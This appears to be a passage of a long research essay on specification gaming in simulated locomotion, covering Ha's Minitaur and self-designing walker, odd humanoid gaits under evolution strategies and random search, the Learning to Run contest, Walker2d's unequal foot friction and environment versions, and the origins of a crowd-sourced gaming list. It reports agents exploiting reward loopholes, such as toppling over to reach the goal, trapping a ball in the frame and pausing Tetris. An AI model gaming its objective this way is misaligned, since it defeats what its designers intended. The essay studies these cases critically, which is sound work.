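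4. Find the original size of the ball. Ha's post doesn't give it, and the current task file may contain the smaller ball. The repository's history might still have the earlier version.
5. Train new policies with the large ball, using several seeds. For most tasks, Ha recommends a 64-core machine and scoring each candidate on the average of 16 attempts.

The first three steps might take an afternoon. The fourth could be impossible if Ha never uploaded the version with the large ball, though trying a range of ball sizes might be enough. The repository has no labelled releases, so a reader would have to use commit dates to work out which code goes with the November 2017 post.

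Gym is the part that has most clearly stopped working. According to the README, estool breaks with version 0.10.0 and later because the interface changed. For example, Coumans's file names its main functions `_reset` and `_step`, while later versions expect `reset` and `step`. A programmer could fix this with small changes, including one to handle Gymnasium's separate reporting of termination and truncation.

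The engine, PyBullet, is still easy to get, and MSYS2, a software collection for Windows, packages it for Python 3.14. According to the README, versions newer than 1.6.3 might work, but Ha hasn't tested them. Coumans's file loads the robot's body from PyBullet's own data files, so a newer version could supply a Minitaur with a slightly different hole. A failure to trap the ball would then be weak evidence about what happened in 2017. By default, Coumans's file also varies the robot's physical properties at the start of each attempt, so even a saved policy should be tried many times.

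The crowd-sourced list links to the clip through RawGit, a file-hosting service that announced in 2018 that it was shutting down. If the link is dead, a reader could look for the clip on the service that the estool README now uses to load other animations from the same collection.

The closest thing to a repeat is *Open Safety Gym*, a set of PyBullet tasks by a programmer who uses the name riveSunder and credits Ha's post as an inspiration. In one task, a Minitaur carries a sphere and incurs a cost when the sphere falls below a set height, whether or not it touches the ground. With a suitable height, this rule would detect a ball that had slipped into the frame, which Coumans's rule would not. But the cost is separate from the reward, so an agent trained on the reward alone could still trap the ball. riveSunder describes training only a two-wheeled robot without cargo, so the project doesn't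 show whether a Minitaur would learn the trick again.

The ball-trapping gait counts as re-runnable if the larger ball can be recovered, and as documented if it can't. The duck policy is fully re-runnable, but people don't retell it.

### A walker that designed its own legs

A year later, Ha (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, let simulated robots change their bodies while they learned to move. One was the walker from BipedalWalker, a Box2D task in Gym. The walker is a head on two legs that has to cross rough ground without falling. The reward is mostly for distance. A walker that reaches the far end scores a little over 300 points, and the task counts as solved when the average score is above 300.

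Ha put the lengths and widths of the four leg parts into the same list of numbers as the network's weights, so the optimizer treated a longer shin much like a stronger connection. He used a population-based form of REINFORCE. It shares a name with the algorithm behind the jumping walkers of Duan and colleagues, but that one randomly varies the individual actions. Ha's version draws the whole list at random before each attempt and keeps it fixed until the end. After scoring $N$ candidates, it updates the average $\mu_j$ of each number:

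$$\mu_j \leftarrow \mu_j + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(w^i)\,\frac{w^i_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

Here $w^i_j$ is the value of number $j$ in candidate $i$, $R(w^i)$ is that candidate's score, $\sigma_j$ is the current spread of number $j$, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If candidates with longer legs tend to score higher, the average leg gets longer. The population was 192 candidates, and each candidate's score was its average over 16 attempts.

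In the main experiments, no leg part could grow or shrink by more than 75%. Within those limits, the walker with adjustable legs took 12 hours to solve a harder course with obstacles and pits, compared with 40 hours for the standard body.

The falling walker comes from a section at the end called "Bloopers", about things Ha tried that didn't work. When he removed the limits, the optimizer usually gave the walker longer rear legs early in training, so that it could tumble further along the course. He then tried a different formula for turning a learned number $w$ into a leg size:

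| Learned number $w$ | Size with limits, $1 + 0.75\tanh(w)$ | Size without limits, $e^{w}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 times the original | 1.0 times the original |
| 1 | 1.57 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 55 |

With the second formula, each extra unit of $w$ multiplies the leg's length by 2.7. The walker became extremely tall and "solved" the task (Ha's quotation marks) by toppling over and landing near the exit.

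Sims had to prevent this trick in his tall creatures, but here the reward is for distance, not speed. The walker's head sits on top of its legs, so a fall carries it forward by about the length of its legs. If the legs were originally 2 metres long and the exit was 80 metres away, they would need to grow to 40 times their original length, which takes a $w$ of only about 3.7. A fall normally stops a walker from collecting any more reward, but a walker as tall as the course is long has collected nearly all the available reward by the time it hits the ground.

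The loophole is again in the reward function, which rewards distance without requiring steps. An ordinary walker with a fixed body gains only a couple of metres by falling over, but Ha let the legs grow, so a fall could gain much more.

Ha writes that he released the code and all the pretrained models needed to reproduce the paper's results. The bloopers aren't among those results, so the models may not include the giant walker. The experiment should still be easier to repeat than the one with the ball, because the paper gives both formulas and someone could swap one for the other. It may need a lot of computing time, since Ha warns that some of his experiments took days on a 96-core machine. He doesn't say which of the two courses the giant walker fell across, or what it scored.

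### How the two stories reached the list

*Specification Gaming Examples* has an entry for each case, and both get the basic facts right. They describe the Minitaur as "a four-legged evolved agent" trained to carry a ball on its back, and the walker as an "RL agent" that can modify its own body. These labels follow Ha's descriptions, but they make the methods sound more different than they are, and Ha points out the connection between them. CMA-ES and population-based REINFORCE both sample candidates around an average, score each one on whole attempts, and use the scores to move the average.

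The smaller details are less reliable. In the Minitaur entry, the robot drops the ball into "a leg joint", but Ha described a hole made for the legs. A ball wedged in a moving joint might jam it, so someone rebuilding the robot from the entry could look for the wrong mechanism. The entry also lists the author as "Otoro", the name of Ha's website, while the walker's entry lists "Ha", so a reader would naturally take them for two people. In the walker's entry, the walker falls forward to "reach the goal", a slightly better result than landing near the exit. The entry also omits that the giant legs appeared only after Ha removed the limits he used everywhere else.

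Both entries still describe the method more accurately than the one for Code Bullet's walker, which has no public code. Every correct detail in the two entries is also in Ha's prose, which names the optimizer right next to the ball clip, so there is no need to credit his repositories for the accuracy. The code does add one useful fact, the rule for ending an attempt, but the Minitaur entry leaves it out. Rereading Ha's post would also have been enough to correct the "leg joint" mistake, without opening the code.

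## Odd running styles in research papers and their videos

Some odd gaits are on record only because researchers mentioned them in a sentence or two of a paper about something else. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that Gym's Humanoid, when trained with evolution strategies, learned "a very wide variety of gaits", including walking sideways and backwards. It adds that unusual gaits "are never observed with TRPO", a standard reinforcement learning method. The first claim is well supported, but the second depends on how many TRPO runs the researchers watched, and the paper doesn't give a number.

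### Sideways and backwards walkers

ES (evolution strategies) varies the policy's weights at random, much like the method that gave Ha's walker its giant legs. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) instead adds randomness to the individual torques and limits how much each update can change the policy.

Salimans and colleagues were mainly interested in training speed. With 1,440 processor cores, they needed about ten minutes to train a Humanoid that scored 6,000 points. They don't give the task's version number, but Jackson and Channon, who later rebuilt the experiment, identify it as Humanoid-v1 in *Neuroevolution of Humanoids that Walk Further and Faster with Robust Gaits*.

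OpenAI's blog post *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) has videos of several of the walkers and links to the code. It attributes the variety in their gaits to the local optimum each run happened to reach, but gives no seed or score for any walker. All these walkers were trained with evolution strategies, so the videos document the variety but can't be used to test the claim about TRPO.

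Humanoid's reward increases with speed in one direction and doesn't depend on which way the figure faces. Walking backwards seems better described as "unusual" than as an "exploit", because the figure is on its feet, taking steps and moving in the rewarded direction. Someone who wanted a humanlike walk could still call the missing facing requirement a loophole.

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, suggest a way to sort such cases. They trained a similar humanoid at DeepMind, and its behaviour varied a lot between random seeds. They suspected a local optimum when the differences came with slower learning or a lower final score, and an alternative solution otherwise.

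By that test, Salimans and colleagues probably saw some of each, since their unusual gaits scored between 70% and 100% of the best result. They call this "slightly worse", but the percentages can understate differences in speed because Humanoid gives a bonus for staying up. Suppose the best walker scores 8,000 and a sideways walker scores 5,600, or 70%. About 5,000 points of each score come from the bonus. That leaves 3,000 points for movement for the best walker and 600 for the sideways walker, which may be going at a fifth of the speed.

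Jackson and Channon trained 20 walkers under the default reward, and many of them slid along the floor with small foot movements. Jackson and Channon then added a rule that ended the episode if the torso moved too far from the point midway between the feet, and the median speed more than doubled. The rule only removed options, so the faster gaits had already been possible without it, and many of the shufflers were probably stuck in a local optimum. The reward may also have encouraged shuffling, because cutting the effort penalty to a quarter of its value halfway through each episode had a similar effect on speed.

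Even under the stricter balance rule, one of the best walkers still moved oddly, dragging itself forward on one leg while pumping an arm. Jackson and Channon don't mention any default walkers that went sideways or backwards, so those walkers don't confirm the original report.

The size of the network that produced the shuffling gait is unclear. Salimans and colleagues describe two layers of 64 units, but the configuration file in their released code has layers of 256. Jackson and Channon write that they used 256, but their estimate of about 30,000 parameters fits layers of 64, since layers of 256 would need about 167,000.

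### A hundred seeds of random search

Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht, of the University of California, Berkeley, reported similar gaits in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. Their policies have no neural network, and each torque is just a weighted sum of the observations. In its basic form, their algorithm updates the weights $\theta$ as follows:

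$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[r(\theta+\nu\delta_k)-r(\theta-\nu\delta_k)\right]\delta_k$$

Each $\delta_k$ is a random direction for nudging the weights, $\nu$ is the size of the nudge, $N$ is the number of directions tried, $r$ is the score for an episode, and $\alpha$ sets how far the weights move. If nudging the weights one way gives a higher score than nudging them the opposite way, they move in the higher-scoring direction. The version for Humanoid also rescales the observations and the updates.

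Training took little enough compute to repeat with 100 randomly chosen seeds on Humanoid-v1, in Gym 0.9.3. Some of the figures hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion, all on seeds where training was slow. The paper doesn't give a count of these gaits, but Recht (2018) writes in a blog post that Humanoid was slow to train almost a quarter of the time, and that those seeds led to "rather peculiar gaits". This suggests that up to about 25% of seeds produced odd gaits, which is a better estimate than most of the well-known stories provide.

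The three researchers trained their figures on Humanoid-v1 without its bonus for staying up, because with it the figures learned to stand still for the whole episode. They restored the bonus for testing. They also point out that a figure can score slightly more than 5,000 by standing still and then falling forward at the end. Under the current formula, a metre of progress is worth about 83 points, so a well-timed fall might add a few dozen. Some researchers had set the threshold for Humanoid at only 2,500 points, which a figure could reach by standing still for half an episode.

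Recht's post has clips of four gaits that reach 6,000 points, and he says none of them looks particularly realistic. If version 1 weighted speed as the current version does, 6,000 points requires an average speed of only about 0.8 metres per second, or slightly more to offset the penalties. That is a slow walking pace, which many strange gaits could reach. Recht doesn't give the seeds or explain how he chose the clips.

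Another clip in the post is a better candidate for an exploit gait. It shows the top scorer, with 11,600 points, moving with what Recht calls "a very goofy gait that might not work in reality". A local optimum is a less plausible explanation here, because he knew of no gait that scored higher. He suspects the simulator, since MuJoCo smooths out the abrupt forces of contact to speed up its calculations. The gait is a simulator exploit if it depends on that smoothing, but if it would work just as well with more accurate contacts, the figure is only running fast under a reward that ignores style. Replaying the policy with harder contacts and a shorter time step could show which explanation is right, but Recht doesn't report such a test.

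### How much "never observed" can support

Salimans and colleagues saw no odd gaits with TRPO, and took this as a sign that ES and TRPO explore in qualitatively different ways. In their main comparison with TRPO, they ran ES with six seeds, but on six simpler tasks that didn't include Humanoid. They repeated their Humanoid speed test seven times, but that test used ES, not TRPO. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* points out that they don't say whether those trials used different seeds.

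As with the HalfCheetah clips, a gait with a true rate of $p$ has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ of never appearing in $n$ independent runs. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

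| Runs with no odd gait | 95% upper bound on the true rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |

Even after six normal runs, TRPO could still produce an odd gait more than a third of the time. If the true rate were 25%, roughly the share of slow seeds in Recht's account, all six runs would look normal 18% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 25% with 95% confidence takes 11 normal runs, and ruling out 5% takes 59.

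The OpenAI team may well have run TRPO many more than six times, and "never observed" seems to be based on general experience. But a run counts towards $n$ only if somebody watched the result, because a learning curve doesn't show which way a figure is facing. Fifty runs with the same unusual setting would also be little evidence about TRPO with other settings.

Heess and colleagues provide some evidence against the broader idea that only methods like ES produce odd gaits. They used a version of PPO, which they describe as an approximate form of TRPO and which, like TRPO, adds randomness to the torques. They write that their humanoid was prone to exploit gaps in the task specification, get stuck in local optima, or both, "resulting in entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". This doesn't refute the claim about TRPO on Gym's Humanoid, because their humanoid had 21 motors instead of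 17 and ran obstacle courses. Randomness in the weights can also get rid of odd gaits. Plappert and colleagues used it to get HalfCheetah off its back.

### The Learning to Run contest

The crowd-sourced list has an entry, credited to conference talks, about hopping, "pigeon jumps" and diving in Learning to Run, a 2017 contest in which many teams trained the same simulated body. *Learning to Run challenge* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018), the organisers' account, mentions none of these behaviours and says only that the submissions produced "engaging (and sometimes comical) visuals".

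The body had a trunk and two legs, with 18 muscles in place of motors. It was flat, like Walker2d, and lived in OpenSim, a simulator for studying human movement. Between June and November 2017, 442 teams made 2,154 submissions. Their runners had ten seconds to get as far as possible over soft balls fixed to the ground, sometimes with a weakened hip muscle. The score was

$$\text{score} = d - \lambda\int_0^{T} F(t)\,dt$$

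Here $d$ is the distance in metres the pelvis has moved forward when the attempt ends at time $T$. $F(t)$ is the overall ligament force, which the organisers calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared forces in each ligament. The weight $\lambda$ is $10^{-7}$. The attempt ended early if the pelvis sank below 0.65 metres.

The organisers wanted the second term to discourage movements that would injure a joint, but they mistakenly set $\lambda$ far too low. A runner whose ligaments pulled with an overall force of 10,000 newtons for the full ten seconds would be penalised just 1 centimetre. This is a reward loophole, because a runner could force its joints against their limits with almost no penalty.

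The better runners moved their hips through a wider range than people do, and they landed with their knees too bent. It isn't clear that the loophole caused this. Kidziński and colleagues suggest that the hip movement may come from the flat body, which can't swing a leg outwards to clear the ground. They don't report testing a stronger penalty.

The scoring rule also lets a runner dive for extra distance just before time runs out, because falling ends the attempt but doesn't reduce the distance already covered. A pelvis dropping freely from 0.95 metres takes about a quarter of a second to reach the height that counts as a fall. If the dive gained half a metre, it would add about 1% to the contest's top score of 45.97. Such a dive would be a reward loophole, but a mild one, since human sprinters also lean at the finish.

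Simulator exploits were less likely to raise a team's score. Some teams sped up training by making their own copies of the simulator less accurate. But the organisers ran the scored attempts themselves, and a team's controller could send only muscle signals. A gait that relied on errors in a team's faster copy would probably have failed in the scored attempts.

Kidziński and colleagues compared the better runners with people, but their method could easily miss a hop. They averaged the hip, knee and ankle angles over the cycle from one landing of a foot to the next landing of the same foot. A figure that hops on both feet also has this cycle, and the angles of one leg don't show what the other is doing. Averaging would also blur a single dive at the end.

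The organisers refer readers to two other papers for the entrants' methods, one of which they wrote jointly with top teams. "Pigeon jumps" could come from either paper or only from a talk. A talk by someone who had watched the entries would be a good source, but readers would need a recording or slides to check it. The contest website might have been an even better source, because it showed an animation of each participant's best attempt next to the score. If those animations survive, someone could count how many of the entries hopped.

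One entrant did write about hopping, apparently in a smaller contest that the organisers held first. It used the same set of muscles but lasted only five seconds. The winner, syllogismos, in *Learning to Walk*, describes the top four:

| Place | Method | Gait | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TRPO | walking or running | 28.65 m |
| 2 | TRPO | hopping | 22.45 m |
| 3 | TRPO | hopping | 19.20 m |
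| 4 | CMA-ES | walking | 17.28 m |

According to syllogismos, the hoppers hopped from early in training and just got better at it. The winning figure started with a drunken lurch, always stepping with its right leg and dragging the rest of its body, and only later learned to run. syllogismos thinks the hoppers settled on a gait too early. The runner went 28% further than the best hopper under the same rule, which supports this view, so hopping was probably a local optimum and not an exploit gait. The hoppers also show that TRPO can settle on an unusual gait, although Salimans and colleagues used a different body.

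The same post describes something close to a sprinter's dive at the finish. syllogismos had the impression that some figures stretched out a leg just before time ran out, but admits to speculating. In the main contest, stretching a leg would have gained nothing by itself, because only the pelvis counted.

The organisers hoped that a body with realistic muscles would move more realistically than the motor-driven bodies in Gym, which they say typically end up with unnatural gaits. The better runners pushed off and lifted their legs at roughly the right points in the stride, but their knees bent furthest about 80% of the way through it, compared with 65% in people. All the teams used the muscle-driven body, so the contest can't show whether the same methods would have produced less realistic movement with motors.

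### DeepMind's locomotion video

The video accompanying the paper by Heess and colleagues shows simulated bodies running, jumping over gaps and hurdles, and steering around walls. The researchers rewarded the bodies mainly for forward speed and didn't design a separate reward for each skill. They chose the humanoid clips to show several ways of handling each terrain, and deliberately included some of the less attractive ones.

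The video is easy to follow without the paper, so it is easy to share on its own. A journalist who had seen only the video could accurately report that the humanoid had learned to jump hurdles, but couldn't tell whether a strange run was typical, the best of many, or included for variety. They also wouldn't know that Heess and colleagues had tried two rules for ending an episode, one based on the distance between the head and the feet and the other on the head's height above the ground.

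Heess and colleagues attribute the humanoid's odd gaits in general to gaps in the task, local optima or both, but they don't explain each strange run. To apply their test to a particular clip, a viewer would need to know how quickly that humanoid learned and its final score.

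## Walker2d's unequal feet and the problem of environment versions

Walker2d, the two-dimensional, two-legged body in Gym and Gymnasium, had feet with unequal friction for years. According to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page, versions 2, 3 and 4 gave the left foot a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. Version 5 gives both feet 1.9. A limp in the older versions could therefore be a sensible way to walk on unequal feet, but if a report leaves out the version number, readers may mistake the limp for a failure of learning or a trick.

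The mismatch lasted at least six years, from version 2's release in 2018 to version 5's in October 2024. It may be much older, since the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the post announcing the new tasks, dates the body models to around 2012.

It isn't clear who first noticed the mismatch. The documentation links the repair to a GitHub issue but doesn't name who raised it. The Farama Foundation's release notes credit the version 5 tasks as a whole to the user Kallinteris-Andreas, presumably the Andreas Kallinteris who co-wrote the Gymnasium paper. Kallinteris may have found the mismatch himself or fixed it after somebody else reported it. The notes already list the new tasks in February 2024, so it was probably found before then. An earlier edition of the *Walker2D* page, written when version 4 was the newest, describes the changes in versions 3 and 4 but doesn't mention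 the feet, so a researcher at that time would have had to open the body file to find the mismatch.

### How hard each foot can push

A foot slips when the horizontal force on it exceeds its friction value $\mu$ times the load $N$ that it carries:

$$F_{\max} = \mu N$$

Walker2d is flat, so this force can only act forwards or backwards. The floor has a friction value too. According to the MuJoCo documentation, the engine uses the higher of the two values unless one surface has priority over the other. The foot's own value therefore matters only if it is higher than the floor's. With a load of 100 newtons on each foot and no priority set, the limits would be:

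| Floor's friction value | Left foot's limit | Right foot's limit | Left ÷ right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or less | 190 N | 90 N | 2.1 |
| 1.0 | 190 N | 100 N | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 190 N | 150 N | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 190 N | 190 N | 1.0 |

The *Walker2D* page doesn't give the floor's friction value, but it states that the right foot slides less in version 5, which could only be true if the floor's value is below 1.9. The examples that follow assume it is 0.9 or less.

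The limits are also approximate, because MuJoCo's contacts are slightly soft. A foot can creep along the ground even when the force on it is below the limit, and the documentation suggests settings to suppress this.

### When a limp makes sense

Unequal grip affects a walker only if the walker pushes hard enough to slip. *Footstep Adjustment for Biped Push Recovery on Slippery Surfaces* (2021) notes that a biped will inevitably slip if the ground has less friction than its gait requires. A gentle walk that needs a friction value of 0.5 would work equally well on both of Walker2d's feet, but with a gait that needs 1.2, the left foot would hold and the right foot would slide.

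Suppose a walker is speeding up from a standstill and puts 400 newtons of downward force on each foot in turn. If it pushes forward equally hard with both feet, the right foot's weaker grip limits it to 360 newtons per step. If it pushes as hard as each foot's grip allows, it gets 760 newtons from the left and 360 from the right, an average of 560, which is 56% more, provided the motors are strong enough. The advantage would shrink at a steady speed, when the forward pushes only have to make up for the braking at each landing.

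A walker might also save effort by dragging its right foot. Dragging a foot for a metre with 100 newtons pressing down on it takes 90 joules for the right foot and 190 for the left. The natural limp for this body is therefore to plant the left foot and drag the right.

Such a limp would not be an exploit gait. The physics engine is simulating the body as the file defines it, and the walker is moving forward on its feet, as the designer wanted, so the mistake is in the body. A real robot with one worn sole might do well to limp in the same way.

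But walkers also limp for reasons other than friction. *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018) describes training a body modelled on Walker2d in DART, another physics engine. Depending on the network's starting weights, the body hopped on both legs, ran with one leg dragging the other, or ran normally. If friction were the only cause of limping, changing the starting weights wouldn't change the gait this way.

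Nobody appears to have measured how the mismatch affects Walker2d's gait. *On Learning Symmetric Locomotion* (Abdolhosseini, Ling and colleagues, 2019) comes closest. It trained PyBullet's version of the walker five times with each of several methods and compared the movements of the left and right hips. On its index, where lower means more symmetrical, ordinary training scored 1.06 and methods that encouraged symmetry scored between 0.16 and 0.57. The paper doesn't mention the friction of the feet, so its result can't show whether the asymmetry came from the walker's body or from the gait it happened to learn.

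*Vibration of Soft, Twisted Beams for Under-Actuated Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) has the nearest measurement of the effect of unequal friction, though in a four-legged robot that moves by vibrating. Cutting the friction of the robot's left feet by 58% made its motion more asymmetrical. Walker2d had a similar gap, with 53% less friction on its right foot than on its left. But the researchers chose the vibrations themselves, so the result doesn't show whether a learning algorithm would learn to limp.

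Someone could test this fairly easily in version 5 by training walkers on the standard body file and on a copy with the right foot's friction set back to 0.9. Comparing version 4 with version 5 directly would be less clean because other things changed too. If limps are just a product of training, walkers should drag the left and right feet about equally often. If friction matters, walkers with the altered body should drag the right foot more often. If both feet were equally likely to drag, 15 or more of 20 limping walkers would drag the right foot only about 2% of the time.

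### What else changed between versions

The Farama Foundation gives this history for the MuJoCo tasks:

| Version | First release | Connection to MuJoCo | Changes that matter for gait reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gym 0.0.1 (2016) | not stated | first release |
| 1 | Gym 0.1.0 | not stated | corrected configuration errors |
| 2 | Gym 0.9.5 (2018) | mujoco-py, 1.50 or later | new connection to the engine |
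| 3 | Gym 0.12.0 | mujoco-py | users can change the reward and body |
| 4 | Gym 0.24 (2022) | MuJoCo's own Python module | new connection; custom body files removed |
| 5 | Gymnasium 1.0.0 (2024) | MuJoCo's own module, 2.3.3 or later | equal feet, corrected rewards, any body file |

The connection, called a binding, is software that lets Python code control the engine. A new binding usually comes with a new engine release. For version 4, the Farama Foundation gives the minimum MuJoCo release as 2.1.3 on the *Walker2D* page but as 2.2.0 in its version 5 announcement, so even careful readers could set up slightly different simulations.

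The binding changes in versions 2 and 4 cast doubt mostly on claims about simulator exploits, because a newer engine may lack the error that a gait relied on. They matter much less for claims about reward loopholes.

An engine upgrade can also reveal an old mistake in a model. In Pusher, where a simulated arm pushes an object, that object was lighter than air. According to the Farama Foundation's release notes, this began causing problems with MuJoCo 3, so the maintainers blocked Pusher's version 4 on that engine and corrected the model in version 5. A policy that pushed the object well on MuJoCo 2 could have failed on MuJoCo 3 under the same task label.

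#### Contact forces that read as zero

The observations for Ant, a four-legged body, are supposed to include how hard the ground presses on each of its parts. According to the GitHub bug report *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, these readings, which made up 84 of Ant's 111 observations, were always zero under MuJoCo 2.0. Users found the same fault in Humanoid. The ground still held the bodies up, so the fault was in the readings, not the physics.

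The maintainers preferred to stay on the older engine, but users could override the requirement to use it. After more than two years of further Gym releases, *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* (JamesKCS, 2022) reported only zero contact forces across 10 million random actions.

This casts doubt on any explanation that depends on the penalty for hard contacts, which the task code calculates from these readings. Someone who watched a Humanoid slam its feet down under MuJoCo 2.0 might conclude that it had found a way around the penalty, when there was no penalty. It also casts doubt on conclusions drawn from a failed replay, because a policy trained on an older engine would have learned to use the readings and might stumble when they all became zero. HalfCheetah and Walker2d have no contact penalty, so the fault does not undermine explanations of their gaits that rest on the reward.

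Version 4 made Ant's contact readings optional and switched them off by default. Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, a copy of a later bug report, argues that the experiment behind this decision compared two set-ups with different reward functions. If so, the experiment couldn't show what the readings contributed. The Farama Foundation's announcement of version 5 lists a fix for a contact penalty that had always been zero, so moving to a newer engine did not restore the penalty everywhere.

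#### Survival reward for fallen bodies

Walker2d earns one point per action for staying upright. Before version 5, according to the Farama Foundation, it received this point on every action, even after it had fallen or leaned too far. By default, though, the episode ends as soon as the walker falls, so it could collect only one unearned point, on the action that ended the episode.

One point is 5% of the survival reward for a walker that dives and falls after 20 actions, but only 0.1% for one that stays up for 1,000. The bug therefore matters most to reports about the early stages of training, when most walkers fall quickly. The Farama Foundation found that fixing it made learning faster.

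Users can also switch off the rule that ends the episode when the walker falls. If an older version of the task still rewarded a fallen walker with the rule off, the walker could collect up to 1,000 points by lying still. The documentation doesn't make clear whether the bug worked this way, so anyone who reports a walker that learned to lie down should check that release's code and state whether the rule was on.

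#### Mislabelled reward logs

Some of the errors that version 5 corrected were in the logs that each task produces alongside the reward. The Farama Foundation reports that the effort penalty entry sometimes contained the contact penalty instead, and that some position readings were one simulation step out of date. These errors would not have affected learning from the reward, but a researcher who used the logs to work out why a strange gait scored well could have blamed the wrong part of the reward. A diagnosis based on separate reward terms is therefore weaker if the experiment used version 4 or earlier, unless the researcher recalculated the terms.

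### What makes runs easier to trace now

Since version 1.0.0, Gymnasium has stored an environment's seed even when the user didn't choose one, according to the Farama Foundation's release notes. Researchers who notice an odd gait can look up the seed if the program is still running or they saved the value. This seed controls only the randomness in the environment, such as the starting pose, so the training code needs its own seed.

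Pinning software versions means listing the exact release of every library so that someone else can install the same set. A task label such as "Walker2d-v5" doesn't do this. The installation command in the announcement of version 5 accepts any Gymnasium release from 1.0.0 onwards, and the tasks accept any MuJoCo release from 2.3.3 onwards. Two people who followed the same instructions a year apart could therefore run "Walker2d-v5" on different releases of the physics engine.

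Some changes in recent releases would show up in a pinned list of package versions but not in a task label. In December 2025, Gymnasium 1.2.3 replaced the package that supplies Box2D, the engine behind BipedalWalker. The Farama Foundation doesn't report any effect on how bodies move, but a gait that relied on a quirk of the old package would be worth checking. In April 2026, version 1.3.0 corrected a tool that rescales rewards during training. The tool had worked differently depending on whether the user trained on one copy of the task or several at once.

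Pinning a version works best while the old software can still be installed. Researchers can still run Walker2d with unequal feet because Gymnasium kept version 4, but David Ha's Minitaur policies need a much older set of libraries.

Researchers also need to save the body file, and version 5 has made this more important. The Farama Foundation shows users how to load a small commercial humanoid, the OP3, into "Humanoid-v5" with the effort and contact penalties set to zero. The environment is still called "Humanoid-v5", although its body and reward are different.

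Labels can also mislead across collections of tasks, because a report about "the MuJoCo walker" could refer to Walker2d or to one of several similar walkers. The Farama Foundation's *ma walker2d* page describes a task in which several agents each control part of the walker. Version 1 of the task uses Gymnasium's version 5 tasks, so "v1" there should mean equal feet. A "planar walker" model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has a default friction of 0.7 and a time step of 0.0025 seconds, compared with 0.002 in Walker2d.

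#### Public records of runs

Experiment trackers are programs that upload a run's settings, scores and often its library versions to a web page during training. If the page is public, readers can see the whole learning curve and not just the final score, although the curve doesn't show how the body moves. They can also find runs that the researchers left out of the paper, unless someone deleted them.

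Sites that host trained models can store a policy with a short replay video, which is the most useful combination for checking an exploit gait. But people tend to upload their best policy from the end of training, so the archive may not include the policies from the first half of the run that kept falling over. A policy file also doesn't contain the physics engine or the body model, so a Walker2d policy trained with unequal feet may move differently when it is replayed with equal ones.

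Researchers could also look for a limp in recorded episodes, without training anything. The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo Walker2d* page offers three public datasets, called simple, medium and expert. These names refer to levels of skill, so a reader can't use them to find walkers that hop or drag a foot. The datasets also can't show how often training produces such gaits, unless they include every run and not only the ones that reached the desired level.

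Even official clips can be poor evidence of what a policy learns. Good First Issue's *Doc Site Gifs Showing With Real Policies* (2026) is a copy of a July 2026 request for volunteers to replace the animations of MuJoCo, Box2D and classic control tasks in Gymnasium's documentation. The existing animations show random movements, so a Walker2d that collapses in one of them hasn't been trained.

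## The crowd-sourced list of specification gaming examples

The crowd-sourced list is a public spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna, lead author of DeepMind's 2020 blog post, started in April 2018. Anyone can suggest an entry. A copy saved in April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, 11 of them about moving bodies.

Readers can usually use the list to find who told a story, but it is less reliable about what the original paper contains. Two of the eleven movement entries link to a paper that doesn't include the claim, and a third probably misstates which point a bicycle circled.

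### From a forum thread to a spreadsheet

One of the list's ancestors is a thread on the internet forum LessWrong, *Examples of AI’s behaving badly*, which the list credits to Stuart Armstrong. The thread opens with six cases:

- A program paused Tetris so that it would never lose.
- A simulated bicycle, which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained to ride to a goal, went round in circles.
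- A soccer robot that earned a reward for touching the ball stayed next to it and vibrated.
- In Eurisko, a program that invented its own rules of thumb, one rule inserted its name as the creator of other valuable ideas.
- Computer-controlled ships in the game Elite Dangerous attacked players with absurdly powerful weapons.
- Programs that guessed people's gender from photos of their irises may have been detecting mascara.

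One commenter looked into the Elite Dangerous case and concluded that it was a networking bug with no learning involved. The commenter later found a post in which one of the game's programmers explained the fault. The same commenter thought the mascara case was a data problem rather than misbehaviour, and wrote that the rest checked out.

Krakovna's list includes all of the six cases except the mascara case. Its entry on the weapons doesn't mention the objection, but it does quote a statement that "some form of networking issue" was the cause, so an attentive reader might wonder what the AI had learned.

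Gwern Branwen's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* contributed more entries. It investigates a popular story about an army's neural network that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned to tell sunny photos from cloudy ones. Branwen collected versions going back decades, which differ on when it happened, whose army it was, how many photos there were and whether the program was a neural network. The most likely origin is a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who suggested after a talk in the early 1960s that the network might be responding to brightness. People who retold the story apparently turned his suggestion into a finding.

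In an essay about the dangers of repeating stories without a source, Branwen argued that people should stop telling the tank story and use real cases instead, and added a section of "Alternative Examples". A sizeable part of the crowd-sourced list comes from this essay, with ten entries crediting Branwen.

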